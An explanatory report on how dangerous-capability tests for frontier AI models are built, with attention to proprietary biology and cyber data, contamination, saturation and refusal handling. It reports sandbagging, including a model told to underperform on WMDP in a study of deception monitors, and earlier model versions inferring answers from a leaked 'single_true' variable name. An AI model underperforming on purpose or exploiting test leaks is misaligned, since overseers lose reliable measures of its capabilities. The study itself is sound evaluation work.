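# Proprietary Domain Data and the Testing of AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities

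## What a dangerous-capability test is made of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause grave harm. These tests usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage of infrastructure, though some developers also test whether a model can do AI research on its own or undermine human control. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The evaluator, whoever builds or runs the test, may be the model's developer, a government institute, a nonprofit, a contractor or an academic group.

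A realistic test needs domain data, which is material from the field the test covers, such as laboratory protocols, exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), network layouts, plant data and records of past attacks. A data holder is the company, operator, agency or expert that controls this data. Many data holders have no part in building or testing AI, and some have good reasons not to share their data.

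Developers run these tests because their own rules call for them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. A typical example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says that test results inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

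Governments test models with national security in mind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assesses models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that have both civil and hostile uses, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). No US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release, but the campaign group behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* wants to change that. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois.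 European rules go further. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the office can request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

### The parts of a test

Most dangerous-capability tests have six parts: a threat model, tasks, an environment, a scoring rule, a human baseline and an argument linking the score to real-world risk. Each part draws on different domain data. Evaluators do not yet build these tests in a standard way. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

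A test starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what skills and equipment, by which steps, and where an AI model could help. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting from historical disasters such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread widely across computer networks, and adding expert surveys and workshops. The finished scenario should name the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The domain data here are incident records and the judgement of people who have investigated attacks or tried to stop them. Evaluators who have neither must guess at which step real attackers fail.

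Published threat models are often vague on these points. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. Outsiders also have little chance to check the reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on third-party validation of its risk models because only an internal advisory group approves them.

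Evaluators choose tasks based on the threat model. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, the tasks should test whether the model can supply that skill. The tasks require material from practitioners' work, such as protocols, failed experiments with their causes, or software with real flaws. General textbook material is a poor substitute. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its report on third-party assessments that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure only ordinary microbiology, and that a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. Evaluators may also have picked the wrong obstacle, in which case a model can fail every task and still help an attacker overcome a different obstacle.

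Tasks also stop being useful once models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, frontier models scored under 2% at its release and 25% by early 2025, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was then soliciting better evaluations. It also noted that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with doctorates scored 69.7%. Open Philanthropy proposed using tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Few people can write such tasks, and the raw material for them is seldom public.

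The environment consists of the model's tools and the system or laboratory it works with. A cyber test might use a copy of a company network, which needs real configurations, software versions and defences to be faithful. A biological test needs equipment lists and knowledge of what an ordinary laboratory stocks. Tools matter as much as targets, because a model with internet access performs differently from one without. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), undertake to be as skilled at getting the most out of a model as relevant attackers would be.

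A test can be unrealistic because of what it provides or what it leaves out. In an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, the evaluator provides the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal. A real attacker would have to find all of these, so the study may make the attack look easier than it is. Law and safety also force evaluators to replace the dangerous steps with harmless stand-ins, which may leave out the difficulty that matters.

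The next part is an answer key or scoring rule. This can be simple for a hacking exercise, because the program either breaks into the machine or it doesn't. A laboratory plan is harder to score, because somebody has to know which steps are essential and which small errors ruin the result. The best evidence for that is a record of procedures that worked and procedures that failed. If nobody can lawfully carry out the whole procedure, the key is based on expert opinion. Evaluators also need to check low scores, because the model may have refused to answer or may have underperformed on purpose (called "sandbagging").

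A model's score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same test. Open Philanthropy asked for baselines from both professionals and novices where the threat model calls for them, with adequate tools, time, training and incentives. This domain data mostly doesn't exist until an evaluator pays to have people such as virologists or penetration testers (people hired to break into systems legally) take the test. Some developers instead compare a new model only with earlier AI systems, which is cheaper. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects that this can make a steady rise in danger look like acceptable progress, since each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

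The last part, the step from score to risk, is the weakest. In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

extra successful attacks per year = people able to try × share who try in a year × rise in their success rate with AI help

An uplift study can estimate the third term, but only under simulated conditions. Estimates of the first two depend on police, intelligence and incident records, which evaluators outside government rarely see. The Frontier Model Forum describes combining uplift results with such estimates, or asking experts and forecasters for probabilities, and acknowledges that there is no established consensus on method. Signatories of the Code of Practice must add a safety margin for the uncertainty, but they can only guess how large it should be if nobody has data on how far off earlier assessments were.

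How much domain data a test needs depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The least demanding approach compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does worse across general science questions, the developer can stop there, having used hardly any specialised data. This usually works for models behind the frontier, but stops working as a model becomes more capable than everything tested before it. The developer must then either show that the model still lacks some necessary skill, which takes expert-written tasks, or simulate a large part of an attack, which takes nearly everything described above. Showing that a model is dangerous is harder than failing to find danger, because sceptics can attribute a high score to an easy test.

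### Access to the model and access to the data

When people complain that evaluators "lack access", they may mean access to the model or access to domain data. Model access ranges from sending prompts and reading replies to inspecting the model's internal calculations, retraining it, or using a version without the training that makes it refuse. The developer controls all of this and can grant it with some engineering. Access to domain data is permission to see and use the protocols, exploits or plant records from which the test is built, and the developer usually cannot grant it.

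The policy literature deals mostly with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about the model, and time, and does not include domain data as a separate aspect. It reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks. Under the Code of Practice, evaluation teams are likewise to receive model access, information, computing budgets, staff and time, with 20 business days as a suitable minimum in most cases. The Code treats domain knowledge as a qualification of the team, which a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field may satisfy. The information owed to evaluators does include "relevant training data" and "test sets", which may be one source of the confusion. But developers can only share data they have, which excludes a vaccine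 maker's laboratory notes or a utility's network diagrams.

Lack of model access and lack of domain data cause different problems. An evaluator with good data but no early access to the model has to wait for the released product, whose safeguards can hide what the model is capable of. Charnock and colleagues point out that any danger then comes to light after release. An evaluator with full access and no domain data can run as many trials as the budget allows, but the questions may have little to do with a real attack, and more access to the model's internals will not fix that. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers, too, "may not have the necessary data or expertise" in highly specialised or classified areas.

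### Five reasons the data are out of reach

Commercial secrecy is the most familiar obstacle. A drug company's failed experiments, a security firm's stock of unpublished flaws and a power company's plant drawings are valuable to competitors or embarrassing to their owners, and often both. Confidentiality agreements help where the two sides already deal with each other. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to protect commercially confidential information if they need to see it. But a data holder outside the AI industry is not a party to the Code and gains little by opening its files. Test questions are also a product, and the seller's interests can bias them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes firms that sell developers training data and also rank their models on private tests, which gives the firms an incentive to write questions that favor their clients' models.

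Classification, privacy law, export controls and contracts with third parties can legally prevent a data holder from sharing data with an evaluator, even when the holder wants to help. The Code of Practice lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods, meaning tests that use a substitute for material the evaluator is not allowed to see.

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Testing conflicts with safety here because the closer the tasks and answers come to a real attack, the more useful they are to an attacker. A complete answer key for a weapons test, for example, would serve as a partial weapons manual. Test results are also sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that leaked details of a model's harmful capabilities, and of ways around its safeguards, could aid adversaries. This problem remains even with money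 and goodwill. An evaluator can restrict who sees the material or make the task less realistic, but either choice makes the result harder for others to check.

Evaluators also have to keep test questions and answers out of a model's training data, because their presence there, called contamination, inflates the score. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) says that a car manufacturer would find it very hard to cheat a properly built crash test, whereas an AI developer can often do well on a test simply by training on its data. Once test data is published, developers can train on it, so it is no longer a reliable test.

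Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can truly solve 40% of the items in a test. Suppose also that 30% of the items have leaked, and that the model always answers those correctly. It gets full marks on the leaked 30% and solves 40% of the remaining 70%:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

The reported score is 58%. If the developer had promised extra safeguards at 50%, the leak alone would have triggered them. An evaluator who knew the leaked share could correct the score to 40% by calculating (0.58 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7, but evaluators seldom know it. Open Philanthropy advises holding back a representative private set and measuring the difference between public and private scores, which would be 18 points in this example.

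Private items can leak during the test, because an evaluator who sends questions to a model on the developer's computers is showing them to the developer. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit not to train on such material, or to store and analyse it, without the evaluator's express permission, but the evaluator has few ways to check that they comply.

The remaining obstacle is that much of the knowledge was never recorded. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as knowing how a healthy cell culture looks or which alarm a plant's operators have learned to ignore. Evaluators have to create this data by paying experts to turn their experience into questions. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine deep domain knowledge with skill in testing AI. Private question sets built this way tend to be small.

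Small test sets give imprecise scores. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a model's true success rate is 40%. If the items are independent and fairly represent the wider field, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), where n is the number of items. It is about 10 percentage points with 25 private items and about 3 with 300. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a 25-item test could return anything from about 20% to 60%. That range includes the contaminated score of 58%, so 25 clean items might not reveal the leak. With 300 items the range narrows to about 34% to 46%, but this requires finding experts willing to write another 275 items.

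## Biology: laboratory know-how and who holds it

A published laboratory protocol lists the materials and steps of a procedure that worked for its authors. It seldom mentions the failed attempts, the signs that something was going wrong, or the change that fixed it. Evaluators want records of these because they suspect that novices get stuck on troubleshooting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is a main obstacle to making a known biological weapon.

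### The holders

Working virologists carry most of this knowledge in their heads. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has built several of the tests that developers use. Its account of the work, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, describes how scientists share this knowledge in lab meetings and hallway conversations. A doctoral student whose experiment has failed shows pictures to colleagues who have spent years on the same technique, and they suggest what to change, usually without anyone writing the advice down. Individual scientists are also the easiest sources to approach, because they can often describe general bench experience without asking an employer to release files.

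University laboratories have notebooks and unfinished datasets. They normally intend to publish the good results, so those data stay private only for a while, but the failures may never be published. Company laboratories hold larger and more uniform sets of measurements, because measuring is part of their business. These are valuable because some kinds of biological data are scarce. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that scientists have successfully collected genetic sequences and protein structures, but functional data, which record what a molecule or organism does, remain scarce. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data "a critical bottleneck" and expects gaps in the data to widen the divide between open and proprietary work.

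Contract research firms run experiments for other companies. A firm that repeats one procedure for many clients sees it fail in many ways. But the clients usually own the results, so the firm can lend an evaluator its staff more easily than its records. Biodefence contractors know how governments assess biological threats, and OpenAI built a question set with one of them, Gryphon Scientific. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science as partners on its long virology tasks.

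Automated "cloud" laboratories, which researchers pay to use remotely, may have the most complete records of failed experiments, because their machines can log every run. The experiments belong to the customers, and neither OpenAI nor SecureBio describes a test built from such logs. Government programmes hold results that private laboratories could not lawfully produce. In October 2024, a US memorandum directed the Defense Department to develop classified tests of AI models' biological capabilities.

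### How SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-documented attempt to turn experts' private experience into test questions. SecureBio first recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research, and those who joined averaged almost six years. Some answered cold emails, but the project was hard to explain that way. Talking to dozens of virologists at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting worked well. SecureBio counts 68 contributors, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives 57, and neither explains the difference.

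The contributors wrote more than 500 questions based on problems in their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the person or model taking the test has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio included only dual-use virology methods, which serve legitimate research but could also help an attacker, and closely related methods. It left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous, so even this private test does not cover the most dangerous material.

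Other experts then reviewed and edited every question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. Next, people without virology training tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio discarded any they could solve. More than a third of the submissions were dropped, leaving 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

The scoring is strict. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and in SecureBio's preferred format an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Blind guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The format also punishes people who know a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The expert's score is then:

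0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23

That is close to the real experts' average. For the human baseline, 36 virologists with internet access answered questions in their stated areas of expertise, excluding any they had helped write or review, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. In the six-statement illustration, o3's score corresponds to judging about 87% of statements correctly. The model was clearly better than the virologists, but not twice as good, even though its score was about double theirs.

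The answer key also affects the comparison. Each key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts match that consensus less well than it had expected, while models match it surprisingly well. It suggests that a model trained on the field's papers, forums and patents has learned something like the field's collective opinion. Open Philanthropy has since funded a comparison between AI models and groups of experts working together, which is fairer because people in real laboratories consult each other.

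When SecureBio ran the test on older models, it found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, outscored the median virologist. Because the test took so long to make, the public had been using a model at that level for more than a year before anyone published the result.

The last step was to restrict who sees the questions. SecureBio keeps holdout sets, questions it shares with nobody, and uses them to check the rest for contamination. It also plants canary strings, unique pieces of text that help reveal whether a test has leaked. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so the developer cannot work on particular questions. Its contracts forbid developers from training on any of the material.

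Developers have closer access to the VCT than those rules might suggest. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as saying that the test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". OpenAI and Anthropic both run it in-house, which presumably requires the answers as well as the questions. Sharing makes their scores comparable, but SecureBio has to take the developers' word that they don't train on the test. Sharing has also made SecureBio's tests a source of income. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several frontier developers, has a research contract with CAISI, and takes part in a contract to supply biological tests to the EU's AI Office.

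### Scores in 2026

Models have kept improving on the VCT since o3. In 2026, SecureBio tested each new OpenAI flagship before release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the summer model.

| Who took the test | Date | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own fields | 2025 | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
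| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | OpenAI, from SecureBio's run |

GPT-5.5 scored 57.8% on the VCT, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. It was the second model SecureBio had seen do this, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The VCT can still tell models apart because the score is well short of full marks. But the human baseline is now much less useful, because nobody knows how a rise from 52% to 58% would affect an attack when both scores are above every expert's.

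SecureBio has written further tests on the same pattern. Unlike the VCT, they have never been described in a full public paper. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any such laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on the pathogens that an expert panel considered most open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% on the molecular biology test. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% on the pathogen test, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored lower than that model on World Class Bio, with 61.6% against 67.6%. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard that spans more than three years and nine companies. When it announced the dashboard, SecureBio said that frontier models had passed the expert baselines and were still improving.

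Refusals complicate all these figures. SecureBio's corrected scores leave refused questions out of the calculation. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper limit. On OpenAI's 60-question tacit-knowledge set, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 right answers. With refusals counted as correct the score is 90%, or 54 answers. If those 16 extra answers are all the refusals, SecureBio's method would give:

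38 ÷ (60 − 16) ≈ 0.86

OpenAI's warning line for this test is 80%. The model's raw score is below that line, and both corrected scores are above it. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids most of this problem.

### Three older ways to build a biology test

The VCT was slow to make, and other evaluators had already tried quicker methods. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, compares several of the results.

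The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an open benchmark from 2024. Its makers removed the most hazardous items and published the rest, including 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because WMDP was made for a different purpose, to help researchers develop ways of making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. By April 2025 OpenAI's o1 was scoring about 87%, against 60% for human experts. Removing the dangerous items had made WMDP safe to publish, but a high score on the remaining questions was little evidence of practical skill. In 2026 OpenAI used WMDP as a convenient set of questions with known answers to study whether monitors notice deception. It told GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, and the model's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

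LAB-Bench, also from 2024, covers everyday research tasks such as reading figures, handling genetic sequences and correcting protocols. FutureHouse, the research organisation that made it, published most of the questions and held back the rest, so that a gap between a model's scores on the two sets would show that it had trained on the public one. But holding back questions did not make their source material private. In one component, ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that FutureHouse inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. By spring 2025, o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, close to the experts' 79%.

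OpenAI took a third approach and commissioned questions that it has never released. It wrote the 60 tacit-knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, covering all five of the stages into which OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat. Some can be answered only by people who know the researchers behind the relevant papers, others only by people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI later built a larger set, TroubleshootingBench, by asking scientists with doctorates to write down protocols they had used in the laboratory. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps substantially. The scientists then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed result, producing 156 questions from 52 protocols. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at 36.4%, the score reached by the top fifth of them.

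Keeping the questions private protected them from contamination but did not keep them difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI is considering retiring both sets because models may have saturated them. The only test of this kind on which the model still scores below OpenAI's warning line uses public material. OpenAI made it by rewriting 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions so that the model must explain the fix in its own words. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. The warning line is 54%, based on the results of 19 scientists. The tests differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a question's format evidently matters as well as the secrecy of its source.

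### What replaced them

OpenAI's newer tests use experimental data instead of experts' recollections. They are meant to detect whether a model could help an expert design something new, which is a more advanced danger. Three of them use unpublished laboratory results from collaborators. The company Velocity Bio supplied measurements of how 411 small changes affect the function of a well-studied human protein. Academic researchers supplied data on how certain animal viruses interact with host cells, and on how viruses that infect bacteria evolve over 30 days. A fourth test, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, concerns variants of a virus used to deliver genes. The model is given some of the measurements and has to predict the others.

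The correct answers in these data are measurements, which no expert panel needs to agree on and which the model cannot have read. OpenAI still took precautions with the human protein, because other researchers have published work on it. It gave the model about half of the measurements and excluded the best-studied variants from those the model had to predict.

Experimental data cannot show how accurate a prediction must be before it is dangerous. OpenAI writes that thresholds for the three new tests are difficult to set, and it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts for its provisional ones. The threshold on the protein test is an R² of 0.60, meaning that the predictions account for 60% of the variation in the results. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.40 and also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI therefore concluded that the model had not reached its highest biological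 risk level, a conclusion that depends as much on the experts' judgment of where danger begins as on the laboratory data.

Two tests that OpenAI retired in the same document show why it made the change. One had the model design DNA sequences and used other AI models' predictions as the answer key. OpenAI worried that it would become hard to distinguish real progress in biology from skill at copying those models' mistakes. The other used good proprietary data about which designed proteins bind to their targets, but the test itself was carelessly built. It was supposed to hide the fact that exactly one candidate in each group of five worked. However, a variable name in the test environment included "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model inferred this fact from it.

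Partial release continues in a stricter form. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 computational biology problems from OpenAI. The company published 10, gave 50 to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and kept the remaining 69. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems. Giving questions to an outside tester allows it to check the developer's figures without exposing the full set.

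### What outsiders can check

In June 2025 Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had disclosed about their biological tests. They found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could at least interpret these, because the developers of the main sets had published example questions and methods. Most of the sets had saturated quickly, but the VCT had not.

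Outsiders could learn much less about the other tests. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without help from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set a fivefold improvement as one sign of significant added risk. The group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the scoring rubric. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy prevents misuse, but they did not think this could explain all of the missing information, since a score's range or the testers' qualifications would hardly help an attacker. They also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions.

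Private tests also prevent comparisons between companies. Outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared three developers' documents and found that each contained useful details missing from the other two.

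OpenAI now discloses more about its biological tests, and its 2026 document gives the number of questions, the number of experts and the origin of the warning line for most of them. A reader still has to trust OpenAI about what the Gryphon questions contain. The VCT allows a better check because an outside organisation owns it. OpenAI's run of GPT-6 Astra gave 55.78% and SecureBio's gave 57.8%, which is close given that the two treat refusals differently.

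Tests based on expert judgement are the hardest to verify. When Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical or biological attack, two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero out of four. With so few raters, replacing one could change the result.

Some of the doubts that Ho and Berg raised would remain even with full disclosure. Written questions cannot measure the physical skill that people acquire by handling equipment, and they barely address whether an attacker could obtain a laboratory. A poor score on a good written test is therefore reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous. Uplift studies in real laboratories are a better test of physical skill. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of 2025 gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was right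 to add safeguards because the tests could not rule it out.

### How much of this needs secret data

Much biological testing uses no secret data. Evaluators can decide what to test from public sources. Pannu and colleagues point to decades of policy on dual-use research, which already sets out the kinds of experiment that worry governments and scientists, and they recommend testing for those capabilities instead of working from lists of dangerous organisms. Several of SecureBio's newer tests, which have models carry out tasks instead of answering questions, also start from public material. In ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild a biological AI tool from its published paper, and SecureBio compares the result with the performance the paper reports. A version of GPT-6 Astra without refusal training reached 83% of that performance. *Five Things* describes another test that needed no confidential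 files, in which RAND, a research institute, examined whether seven AI agents could choose and operate existing biological software. The best models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to combine several steps into a realistic workflow.

Even the VCT relied on nothing secret in the legal or commercial sense. SecureBio met many of the test's contributors at a conference, and they wrote questions about standard, everyday laboratory methods. SecureBio's explanation for the models' success is that they learned the answers from scattered papers, forums and patents. If that is right, much of the knowledge that virologists thought of as unwritten was also not secret, because it was already in public text, in pieces that no single person had put together. For tests at this level, the scarce resource is the time of experts who can write and check good questions,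 and test developers can pay for that time.

The argument is weaker for models that already outperform experts. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it acknowledges that progress is hard to measure where expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai says that tests beyond human expert level will need new tools. If a model and a panel of virologists disagree, only an experiment can show which is right, and the model must not have been able to read the result beforehand.

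Such results must be unpublished, but they need not be secret. None of OpenAI's three new collaborators had to hand over classified work or details of a weapon, and OpenAI describes all three datasets as stand-ins for more dangerous problems. The supply of unpublished results runs out, however, because academic collaborators will want to publish, and new models may then train on the answers. OpenAI already plans to refresh the datasets. A nonprofit can recruit virologists at a conference once and use their questions for years, but to get new experimental results regularly, it needs lasting relationships with laboratories or the money to run its own experiments.

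## Cyber: exploits, vulnerability records and realistic networks

People who test AI models' hacking skills start with far more public material than people who test their biology skills. Much of what hackers attack is software, and anyone can download a lot of it.

The CVE list, an international catalogue, assigns a number to each disclosed software flaw. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity to many of the entries. Researchers publish working exploits for some of these flaws, usually after the software's maker has issued a fix, and free archives such as the Exploit Database collect them. With open-source programs, an old version that still has the flaw gives evaluators a cheap, legal copy of a real target, which has no equivalent in biology. They can install it, let a model attack it, wipe the machine and start again.

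Hacking competitions are another large public source. In a capture-the-flag task, the player has to find a string of text, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable system. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare two strings. Organisers often release their tasks afterwards, and players post write-ups of their solutions.

### What stays private

Public vulnerability records mostly describe flaws that somebody has already found, explained and fixed. They include little about how a particular company connects its machines or what its security staff would notice during an attack.

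| Material | Who holds it | What it would add to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws without a fix | Software makers and the researchers who found them | Tasks whose answers no model has read |
| Bug-bounty reports | Companies that pay for them and the platforms that handle them | Flaws from live systems, and failed attempts |
| Stockpiled exploits | Brokers and intelligence agencies | Proven ways into well-defended software |
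| Network designs | Companies, their suppliers and penetration testers | A faithful environment |
| Alert data | Companies' security teams and outside monitoring firms | Evidence of what defenders notice |

Software flaws that have no fix yet make excellent test questions, but only for a short time. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing a flaw. An evaluator would therefore have to keep finding new flaws, and each test would reveal one to the model's developer.

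Bug-bounty reports, which companies pay outside researchers for, can stay secret much longer. Platforms such as HackerOne handle many of them, and researchers usually need the company's consent to publish. Rejected reports would be useful too, because they record what competent people try without success.

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, largely to governments. An exploit loses most of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw, so its owner has good reason to keep it off an AI company's servers. Intelligence agencies have the same reason to withhold their exploits, which are also classified. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Such a process could in principle use exploits that are never shared with outside evaluators.

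Penetration testers and consultants see many companies' networks, but they work under confidentiality agreements. Monitoring firms hold alert data from many clients, including what their software flagged, what staff investigated and what turned out to be harmless. These records contain personal data about employees, and an attacker could use them to learn which actions go unnoticed.

### Why public tests wear out

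The challenges and solutions for public capture-the-flag tasks are "effectively leaked online", according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the institute's hacking tests. Models train on web text, so their training data may include the solutions. Evaluators used the tasks anyway, partly because hundreds of people had already attempted them, which provides a ready-made human baseline.

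Cybench, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2024, took 40 tasks from four competitions and used the fastest team's time on each as a baseline. Those times ranged from a few minutes to more than a day. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without help. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was solving nearly all the tasks when Anthropic allowed it repeated attempts.

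Newer public tests have stayed useful for less time. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models' scores still differed clearly in July 2026, when CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never gained full control of the program under attack, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 100%.

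David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the firm's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Constantin reports that by late 2025 the team considered those tests "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits from this claim, but the Cybench and ExploitBench scores also support it.

Saturation also makes it harder to settle arguments about progress. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as a major advance in hacking. According to Epoch AI, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on a range of cyber benchmarks. But similar scores are weak evidence that two models are equally skilled when both are near the top of the scale.

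Leaked answers cannot explain all of this, because AISI's own suite has also become too easy for models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 tasks, each testing a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest, expert-level tasks require ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

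AISI had little warning that the suite would run out so soon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the figure was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, or 720 minutes. At that rate, getting from 16 minutes to 720 would take:

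log₂(720 ÷ 16) × 4.7 ≈ 5.5 × 4.7 ≈ 26 months

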